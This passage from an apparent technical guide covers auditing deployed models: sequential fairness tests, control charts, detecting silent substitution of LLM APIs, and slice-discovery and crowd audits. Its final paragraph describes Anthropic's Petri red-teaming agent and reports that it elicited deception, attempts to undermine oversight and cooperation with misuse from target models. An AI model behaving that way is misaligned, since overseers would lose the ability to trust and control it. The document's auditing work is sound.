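Among people in the credit data with the same outcome, a random forest's average predictions differed by 0.034 between those with and without a university education. In the US census data, the gap was 0.09 between people with and without sight problems. (The 0.09 comes from the appendix. The main text gives about 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities.) To measure false alarms, the researchers made each model fair by adding the gap to the lower group's predictions. They ran each test 300 times at each setting.

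The betting test kept its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, which ranged from 1% to 10%, and almost always stopped soonest for a given false-alarm rate. The uncorrected test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate of around 50% or more. The corrected test was slower than the betting test, and it also sometimes exceeded a 10% false-alarm rate when an unfair census model replaced a fair one after 400 steps.

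The insurance experiment tested uneven sampling by region, with 70% of people taken from the south-west in the most extreme case. A logistic regression predicted an average risk of non-repayment of 0.235 for men and 0.174 for women. Betting took longer with these samples than with a representative one, but still beat the corrected permutation test, which had representative data.

These results are good evidence against repeating an ordinary test without correction. They are weaker evidence that betting is the best sequential method, because repeated halving is a wasteful correction and the paper does not compare betting with well-designed interim looks. The insurance data were also synthetic.

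### What later work has improved

With several groups, Chugg and colleagues run a separate game for each comparison and multiply the threshold by the number of games. With ten games and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 200, and at least one game has to reach it. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, combine the games instead and keep the threshold at 20. If all ten games stand at 1.5, none is close to 200, but their product is about 58. If one stands at 400 and the rest at 0.5, the product is below 1, but the average is about 40. The paper's balanced test adds half the average to half the product, and the result exceeds 20 in both cases.

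In their simulations with 250 streams of data, the product was fastest when 75% of the streams had a fault. When very few did, it still had not detected a fault after 1,000 steps. The balanced test nearly matched the better method each time. Multiplying wealth requires the streams to be independent, so it would not suit groups that share members, such as women and southern applicants.

Other researchers have reduced the power lost by using an open-ended test when there is a deadline. Koning and van Meer start from the conventional test that the auditor would run at the end. At each look, they compute the probability that this test will reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming the null is true. The probability starts at 5% and ends at 100% if the conventional test rejects or 0% if it doesn't, so no power is lost. But it may not reach 100% before the end. In their example,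 it passed 99.9% after 77 of 100 observations, which was still not a rejection. However, an auditor who stops early can use the current value as the significance level for a follow-up test.

In *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) keep the betting game but vary the stakes with the time left. In one example, the null hypothesis is a rate of 50%, the true rate is 60%, and a bettor with a wealth of 1 has 20 observations left. The stake with the best long-run growth has less than a 0.1% chance of bringing the bettor's wealth to 20 in time, while a much bolder stake has about a 13% chance. A bettor who is ahead of schedule should instead bet cautiously. The paper's neural network, trained to choose the stakes, had the highest power by the deadline on five of six real data sources.

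A betting test that assumes compliance cannot confirm it, and neither can a fixed-sample test that makes the same assumption. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a likelihood-ratio test that can end in acceptance, rejection or no verdict. With a tolerance of five points and a limit of 4,000 queries, the test needed an average of 191 queries for a model with a 17-point gap in selection rates, and it was right in all 20 runs. For a model with a 9-point gap, it needed an average of 2,349 queries and reached no verdict in a quarter of the runs.

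They also measured the gap among people who truly had high incomes. For one model, the gap was 7.5 points and 80% of runs were inconclusive, whereas a fixed test on all 3,362 available cases was always right. Their stopping thresholds have no exact error guarantee. An auditor who needs one could run a second betting game whose null hypothesis is that the gap exceeds the tolerance. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a similar reversed test for deciding that a medical treatment is not worth pursuing.

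The same betting approach works for accuracy. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses it to test whether a model's error stays below a set level, again with a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. However, the method still needs labels.

### Control charts and change-point detectors

A *control chart* plots a statistic, such as the monthly approval gap, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. Control charts are common in monitoring because they can detect a recent change without first having to outweigh earlier data that showed no problem. False alarms will eventually happen, so the auditor controls how often they occur.

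Suppose the auditor samples 400 applicants from each region every month and both approval rates start near 50%. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is then about 3.5 percentage points. The table compares three rules. The first raises an alarm when a single month's gap exceeds two standard errors, and the second when it exceeds three. The third, a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total. Each month it adds the gap, measured in standard errors, subtracts 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes 5, and a second total does the same for gaps in the other direction.

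| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 5-point gap | Average time to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors | 22 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Three standard errors | 370 months | 18 months | 2.3 months |
| Cumulative sum | About 465 months | About 6 months | About 3 months |

Moving the limit from two standard errors to three makes false alarms 17 times rarer, but delays detection of a five-point gap by more than a year. Accumulating evidence across months improves the trade-off for small, lasting gaps but not for large ones. A betting test has the same trade-off. Lowering α from 5% to 1% raises the threshold from 20 to 100, and the ten-point gap then takes about 460 pairs to detect instead of 300.

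Auditors can also use betting tests to look for recent changes by starting a new game each month. One version that Zhou and colleagues use keeps the lifetime guarantee by dividing the initial stake among the possible starting dates. With the stake split equally over 24 months, the game that starts when the gap opens has to reach 480 instead of 20. That takes about 610 pairs, less than half the 1,310 that the bettor needed after 1,000 fair pairs.

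Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, accepts occasional false alarms in exchange for speed. Xu monitors models that predict which American mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, even if the model still ranks them as well as before. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only how well the model predicts which loans they were. A separate test checks whether the predicted overall level is right.

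Xu's rule for detecting a change in the relation between scores and outcomes starts a new range of plausible values every month and raises an alarm when the ranges no longer overlap. At α = 0.05, it guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average. In data from 2016 onwards, the level test raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The rule for the relation detected that it had weakened for the frozen model in April 2018 and strengthened for the retrained one in August 2019.

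Xu also shows why the choice of statistic matters. Simulations that held the relation between scores and outcomes fixed still reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUC between 2004 and 2015, although the interval is wide (57% to 100%). A control chart of AUC might therefore mostly track chance and changes in the mix of loans.

### Scheduled or continuous testing

A yearly fixed-sample audit is the better choice when the law sets the date, the labels arrive late, or the reader needs an estimate with a margin of error more than an early warning. It has the most power for its sample size and is the easiest to explain. But a fault that starts at a random time runs for six months on average before the next audit. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows, though slowly, reaching 40% after ten yearly tests at the 5% level.

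Planned interim looks suit an auditor who can fix the schedule in advance, for example when data arrive quarterly. The simplest correction divides the false-alarm allowance equally among the looks, so with a 5% allowance, each of twelve monthly tests would use a level of 0.42%. *Group sequential* designs waste less of the allowance because they account for the data that successive looks share. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 looks, such a design had 86.1% power and a betting test had 72.3%. Both stopped after about 140 patients per arm on average when the treatment worked.

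The order reversed when the researchers monitored continuously. They recommend planned looks when the schedule is firm, and betting when unplanned looks are likely or the study may run past its planned end. The two approaches are not sharply separate. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the flexible designs already used in clinical trials are formally equivalent to betting-based anytime-valid tests.

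A betting test is therefore most useful to an outside auditor or regulator who receives a steady stream of decisions, may check again after a complaint, and has to defend a single accusation. It also partly answers a question people asked at NIST's workshops, whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the auditor checks, so the auditor can decide how often to check based on the resources each check takes and the harm a delay would cause. Control charts and change-point detectors are better for the operator's own staff, who need to notice recent changes quickly and can investigate an occasional false alarm with little effort.

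The lender's approval decisions are available every day, so a regulator could run a betting test on the regional gap while the lender's staff keep a cumulative sum chart of it. Default outcomes take a year to arrive, so a yearly fixed-sample audit would suit the claim about predicted and actual defaults. If the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of any false finding in a given year, the betting test and that year's default audit could each use a level of 2.5%, which raises the betting threshold from 20 to 40.

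## Checking that the audited model is still the one in service

The hypothetical lender rents a language model to read bank statements. Its software sends each statement to the provider through an interface (an API), along with a model name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and receives text in return. The lender has no copy of the model. If the provider starts serving a different model under that name, the software keeps working and the answers look much the same, so an audit can go out of date without anyone at the lender noticing.

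Providers have ordinary reasons to change a deployed system. They may store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory (*quantization*), add a safety filter or move to different chips. Sometimes even the provider doesn't notice a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

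*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently. For example, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. For example, on 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known.

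Much of an audit may still apply after a change in how the model is served, but if the model itself has been replaced, the audit result describes a different model from the one now in service. The outputs alone don't show which change has happened.

### The same audit three times in 13 months

Facchini tested how long an audit result lasts by repeating one audit. In the audit, a language model read a start-up's pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders in each comparison had the same pitch and differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Each of 36 names was paired with an elite and a non-elite university in each of three countries (Harvard and the University of Utah, for example), giving 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per model.

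Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In a third round five weeks later, in October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new pitches. Over 13 months, the three rounds took 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available by the same route after a year. In September 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, or 0.47 standard deviations. A year later, under the same name and with identical prompts, the gap was €12,966, or 0.37 standard deviations. Facchini measured nine effects, covering university prestige, gender, origin and the university's country. A joint test rejects the hypothesis that all nine stayed the same (p = 0.005).

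The fall in the elite-university effect itself is statistically significant if each call is treated as a separate observation (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects). But the calls used only 36 names, and calls with the same name tend to get similar results. A stricter test that treats each name as the unit gives p = 0.084, or 0.585 after correction. None of the nine effects individually passed this stricter test. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly good, but it doesn't establish which of the nine figures from 2025 are wrong.

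The October round helps to rule out ordinary variation between runs as the cause of the year's change in GPT-4.1's elite-university effect. The effect was 0.38 in October, almost the same as five weeks earlier, and the change over the year was about ten times as large as the change over those five weeks. For gender and two of the origin groups, the two changes were of similar size. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so these comparisons are a rough guide to the noise.

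### What persisted and what moved

The preference for elite universities was positive in all 16 model-runs with the original pitch. Across the six pitches in October, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions were all with GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because developers train them on similar data.

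This conclusion is well supported for elite universities but may not apply to other biases. Facchini chose this effect partly because the test needed one that was large and present in every model. In GPT-4.1, a preference for French names as large as 0.30 standard deviations disappeared within the year, at least on the less strict test.

The effect also changed form in DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, which showed the preference mainly by funding elite founders more often. The table compares V4 Pro with V3.1, the model from the first audit.

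| Gap between elite and non-elite founders | DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of founders funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Average amount among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount, counting unfunded founders as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

An auditor who tracked only the amounts that funded founders received would have reported that the gap had shrunk by more than two-thirds, even though the overall gap had more than doubled. Auditors who move to a successor model should therefore measure both the decision and the amount, even if the first audit found a difference in only one.

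The two DeepSeek models were measured a year apart, so any difference between them may come from the change of model or from something else that changed in that time. Only OpenAI's old and new models were run on the same day. Their overall patterns differed, but the difference in the elite-university effect was not significant after correction.

The study has other limits. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds, so those rounds fit the theory but don't test a prediction made in advance. The 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them. For GPT-4.1, no billing record survives either, so the only evidence of its identity in 2025 is the code that sent the requests. The study also can't show whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name.

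### Evidence anchoring and notice periods

According to Facchini's theory of *evidence anchoring*, how long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class, and on who controls changes to the model. The lender built its own loan-default model and decides when to change it, so it knows when to audit again. When the provider of a rented model changes it, an earlier measurement of bias no longer applies, though the bias itself may persist across the whole class.

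Facchini proposes that auditors test a provider's successive models and report what they have in common, or that regulators require providers to give notice, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model in every response. Testing successive models suits a claim about direction, such as "these models favour elite universities". It is much weaker for a claim with a tolerance, because the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the 16 runs. The lender's claims have tolerances, so it needs to know which model it is using.

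In October 2026, Facchini also examined 43 passages from public documents to find out how much warning customers get. The stated notice periods ranged from none to six months.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a model | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
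| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek V3.1: withdrawn in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice |

None of these periods covers the year for which New York employers may rely on a bias audit. In the two cases that Facchini could check against a stated period, OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy does allow less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Providers state these periods in documentation they can edit, and none of the standard contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. The lender should therefore ask for a notice clause. One person coded the passages with a language model's help, and contracts that large customers negotiate may differ.

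### Comparing an API with a reference copy

Some providers serve models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama. An auditor can run a copy of such a model and test whether the API's responses come from the same distribution as the copy's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach.

Their test sends the same prompts to the API and the copy several times and measures how similar the responses are. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic, an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

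average similarity within the copy's responses + average similarity within the API's responses − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. Suppose two responses from the copy match in 20 of 50 positions on average, two from the API match in 22, and a response from one and a response from the other match in 17. The statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the auditor shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and recomputes the statistic each time.

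The test had a median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked models, using about ten responses to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints, each a model as served by one company, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of responses from Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

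*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API response per prompt. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor also generates 100 responses with a local copy of the audited model. The auditor then uses the copy to rank the possible next tokens at each step from most to least likely, and scores each response by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API serves the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores, so its percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 40 of the 100 API responses fell in the top fifth, instead of the expected 20 or so, the API would probably be serving something else. A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread.

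The prompts can be ordinary user requests, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognise. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's statistical power over every possible share of altered responses, from none to all. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for models stored with 4-bit weights, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for model equality testing. For 8-bit weights, neither test averaged above 0.16, so an auditor can easily miss mild quantization.

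### Why "the same model" is hard to define

Honest providers do not all serve a model in the same way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several APIs with the randomness turned off and compared the responses with those of a local copy. The API responses never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in chips and software.

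Such differences can cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues compared a model with itself on another type of chip, their test at the 5% level raised an alarm 6% to 9% of the time, and model equality testing did so 8% to 14% of the time. Model equality testing also flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time, mostly because the API left out a space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

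The auditor must therefore decide which differences the null hypothesis should allow. Gao and colleagues allowed two versions of each Llama model, one at full precision and one with 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. An honest provider might also use a different *temperature* (the setting that controls randomness), penalise repeated words or add a default instruction. Allowing for more of these settings reduces false alarms but makes real substitutions harder to detect.

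How much variation the test should allow depends on its purpose. An auditor who wants to accuse a provider of selling the wrong model should allow for every setting an honest provider might use. But a lender deciding whether to repeat an audit should allow for very little variation, because an added instruction could change which applicants appear to have a regular income, even if the provider acted honestly.

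A provider can also make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of responses came from a quantized version of the model, model equality testing detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this situation. It uses a local copy of the model but only one API response per prompt, and it has three steps:

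1. The copy computes how surprising each response is. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives it. The auditor adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total that the copy would expect for its own text, and divides by the standard deviation.
2. The auditor finds the temperature at which these scores add up to roughly zero over the whole batch. Honest settings tend to shift all the responses together, so this removes much of their effect.
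3. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3, and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on the copy's own responses under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, takes the 95th percentile of the count for each, and uses the highest.

In one setup with 200 requests, the endpoint would fail if more than seven responses scored above 3. If a provider sent 10% of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 responses would come from that model.

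The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the legitimate settings, the rate for one model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%.

| Test | Access needed | API requests | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | API text and samples from a reference | About 250 | Set at 5%, but 8% to 14% on another chip | Median of 77% for quantized or watermarked models |
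| Rank-based uniformity test | API text and a local copy | 100, plus 10,000 local responses | Set at 5%, but 6% to 9% on another chip | Average of 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit models |
| API-TAIL | API text and a local copy | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases when 10% of responses were substituted |

API-TAIL was weakest at detecting substitution with the previous release of the same model. When one company supplied the older model, API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution 33% of the time with short responses and 69% of the time with long ones. It almost never detected the substitution with long responses from the developer's own platform. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed when responses were short, so API-TAIL is not a good test for quantization.

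Mei and colleagues report that the two older tests had no power against a 10% substitution when adapted to allow for the same legitimate settings. The earlier results are compatible with this finding because they came from narrower null hypotheses and mostly from larger changes. However, Mei and colleagues adapted the older tests themselves, and in the main comparison they ran model equality testing with two responses per prompt instead of about ten. A separate check with ten responses also found no power against two substitute models.

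### When no reference copy exists

The rank-based test and API-TAIL require the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on closed models such as GPT or Claude. Model equality testing needs only samples and, as *DiFR* (2025) points out, works without access to the token probabilities or the provider's sampling process.

The reference can therefore be another API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three "shadow APIs" (unofficial services that offer well-known models) with the official versions. On mathematics and science questions, responses from one service's GPT-5 differed significantly from the official model's. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

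For a lender that buys directly from the provider, the best available reference is the API's earlier output. If the lender saves several hundred responses on the day of the audit, it can compare later responses with them. This comparison can reveal a change since that day, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

Cheaper methods can run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to its most likely next tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages. An hourly check costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

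The published monitoring covered 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. There was no independent record to check these findings against, and the two companies that replied to questions declined to give details. The published monitoring ended in December 2025, so it can't show what had happened to GPT-4.1 by September 2026.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned these probabilities. They therefore developed a method that uses only the output text. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every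 time.

With three new responses to one such prompt, an unchanged model has a 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, chance of giving the same token every time. With ten responses, the chance falls to 0.2%. The method avoids this problem by averaging over five prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model to a different model.

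Neither method can distinguish a new model from a change in chips or software, so an alarm is a reason to investigate. Stronger proof would need the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues describe *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip that can let a customer check which code and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using them reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 3%.

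### A routine for the lender

The lender should request a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to another model. This prevents some replacements, but other parts of the service can still change. Of the providers Facchini examined, only Anthropic promises without qualification that a fixed version stays the same model, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

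For every response, the lender should log the exact prompt, the model name it requested, the name the provider returned, the date, the settings and the server fingerprint, a code that some APIs return to identify the serving setup. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the files from both years had survived, but could not confirm which model had answered in 2025. A log is still not enough, because a model's results can change while the name in its responses stays the same. Claude Fable 5.1's elite-university effect rose this way from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations between September and October 2026.

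The lender also needs a small set of probe queries taken from its own work. Suppose it keeps 200 anonymised bank statements and runs them twice on the day of the audit. Six answers (3%) differ between the two runs, which measures the ordinary noise. A month later, it runs the statements again, and 25 answers (12.5%) differ from the first run. If we treat the two comparisons as independent, the difference between these rates is about 3.6 standard errors, so the model has probably changed.

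The lender then has to check whether the change matters. If 13 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the error rate has hardly changed. But if most of the new errors concern self-employed applicants, the audit's finding for that group may no longer hold.

Repeating the probes will eventually produce false alarms, as with any repeated test. The lender can avoid most of these by using a control chart or acting only when a change persists for several days. It should also keep the probe statements private, in case a provider treats known test queries differently.

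For Facchini, a deprecation notice (an announcement that a model will be retired), a redirect or a changed fingerprint would trigger a re-audit. The table lists other events that could make the lender's result outdated.

| Event | Where the lender would learn of it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a shutdown date | Deprecation page | The full audit, on the successor, before switching |
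| The provider redirects the name to another model | Changelog | The full audit |
| The returned name or fingerprint changes | Response log | The probes immediately, and the full audit if the model is new |
| Probe answers change and stay changed | Probe results | The audit's main measurements |
| The provider adds a filter or changes a default setting | Release notes | The probes, with extra cases that the change could affect |
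| The lender edits its prompt or settings | Its own change records | The paired queries and any other measurements the edit could affect |
| The lender moves the same model to another host | Its own change records | An equality test, then the probes |

The lender and its auditor should decide in advance how large a change requires a new audit. For example, they might agree to repeat the accuracy measurement if more than 15 of the 200 probe answers change on three consecutive days.

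The lender also has to allow time for the new audit. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which gave customers 92 days. Labelling the 864 bank statements for a new accuracy estimate would take one underwriter 27 working days, before any analysis or changes to the lender's software. A three-day redirect would leave too little time for the labelling. It is safer to audit a likely successor when it is released. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, became available in July 2026, three months before OpenAI announced the shutdown. A lender that can't accept any period without a valid audit could run an open-weight model on its own computers and decide when to change it.

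## Searching for failures nobody specified in advance

The methods so far test claims that somebody has already written down. An auditor can find that the lender's rented language model misreads 10% of bank statements without learning that it counts transfers between a customer's own accounts as salary, because nobody thought to ask about transfers. An *exploratory audit* looks for such problems by starting with the system instead of a claim. It produces suspicions that someone still has to test.

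A conventional default model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, so an auditor can anticipate many of the ways it might fail. People can type anything into a language model, and an *agent* (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) can also take many different actions. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs. No list of claims could cover all these possibilities. But exploration can't replace testing claims, because a search that finds no problem doesn't show that an error rate is within its tolerance.

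### Transcripts and complaints

The simplest way to search is to read a random sample of transcripts. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100, an auditor who reads 300 transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in one in 10,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 for the same chance, and so needs software to sort them first.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes one way to do this. The transcripts came from failed conversations between language models in an experiment, not from real customers, but the steps would be much the same:

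1. A language model describes what went wrong in each conversation, without seeing a list of possible failures.
2. Software converts each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups the embeddings into clusters.
3. The language model names each cluster from its most typical descriptions. A ban on generic words such as "verification" and "communicate" forces it to be specific.
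4. People read the names and typical transcripts and decide which clusters belong together.

A separate model, which was not given the clusters, then checked every conversation for the resulting kinds of failure. The researchers compared its output with the judgments of three experts.

In the experiment, the researchers knew which conversations had failed. Real logs seldom record this, and the usual metrics may not reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of agents in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. An auditor who read only the transcripts with wrong answers would probably have missed this drop in variety.

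Complaints and incident reports avoid this difficulty because users identify the failures themselves. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of three families of open models, and concludes that the software stack around the models is fragile. Tests of the model alone would not reveal faults in that software. But people can only report what they notice. An applicant whose bank statement the model misread sees a rejection and has no reason to suspect an error. The number of complaints also depends on who chooses to complain, so it is a poor measure of how common a failure is. Firms share little information about incidents, according to Rao and colleagues, so the lender may never hear of a failure that another customer of the same provider has already found.

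### Slice discovery

For a conventional model with labelled cases, the auditor can search for *slices*, groups of similar cases on which the model does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice *S* by the condition

average loss within *S* > average loss over all cases + ε,

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and ε is a threshold. The cases should also have something recognisable in common. *Domino* (2022) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays and does badly on patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model may have learned to look for the drain.

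The search begins with labelled cases from outside the training data, because many models fit their training data almost perfectly and make few errors there. An algorithm converts each case into an embedding and clusters the cases by both similarity and error. A person then describes each cluster in words. Nobody has to name the groups beforehand, but the method can't find groups that are missing from the labelled data, such as the applicants the lender rejected.

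*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's descriptions of where a model fails are correct. The researchers trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs, without planting any errors, and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model failed, such as when broccoli is on pizza. The researchers then collected a sample of images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

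Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% when students saw a random selection of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

A slice that looked convincing was no more likely than average to be real. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. This makes sense because the algorithms look for errors, so they may select the snowy photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the ones it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends collecting all the cases that match a description before deciding whether the model does badly on them. The three students who saw the same slice also all agreed on its description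 only a quarter of the time.

### Crowd audits

In a crowd audit, many people who are not professional auditors look for problems or judge how much they matter. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined an automated search with a crowd's judgment.

The search used 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their time. The researchers paired each activity separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, giving 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then chose between them in the role of 20 different people from each group. The researchers subtracted the lowest group's rate of choosing an action from the highest group's rate. If this gap was not significant at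 the 5% level, GPT-5.4 could write a new situation for the pairing, up to three times. Two researchers screened out situations whose wording hinted at the group.

This left 506 cases across all 17 activity categories. In one, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In another, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other political groups did.

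The search made up to four attempts to find a gap in each pairing and stopped when it found one, so some of the 506 cases may be due to chance. With each attempt tested at the 5% level, a pairing with no real difference has at most a 19% chance of producing a case. Even if none of the 804 pairings had a real difference, we would expect only about 150 cases, so most of the 506 are probably real. When the researchers repeated 306 cases on two other models, the groups came out in a similar order in 93% of cases on one model and 94% on the other. The repeats used the same characters, so they don't show whether the gaps would appear with new ones. The atlas also doesn't show how common such gaps are, or whether an agent that has to infer a user's background would behave the same way.

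For the crowd audit, 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between two of the 306 cases, each time picking the one that more deserved review. Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The combined choices still placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, only about 17 cases in total were clearly above or below average.

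The crowd's priorities differed from a ranking by gap size. A larger gap raised a case's priority only in cases about political ideology. Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to groups whose members all made the same choice. In their written reasons, some dismissed a gap when it matched a stereotype they believed. Gender identity cases received the lowest priority, and participants often found it plausible that non-binary people would choose privacy. Crowds are therefore useful for finding out why a gap might matter, but a low ranking is weak evidence that the gap is unimportant.

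### AI agents that probe a model

Another language model can do the searching. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that it has since used to assess every new Claude model. A person writes *seed instructions*, short descriptions of situations to explore. An auditor model turns each seed into a conversation with the target model, playing the user and inventing software tools and their results. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that the first release's 111 seeds, run on 14 leading models, elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

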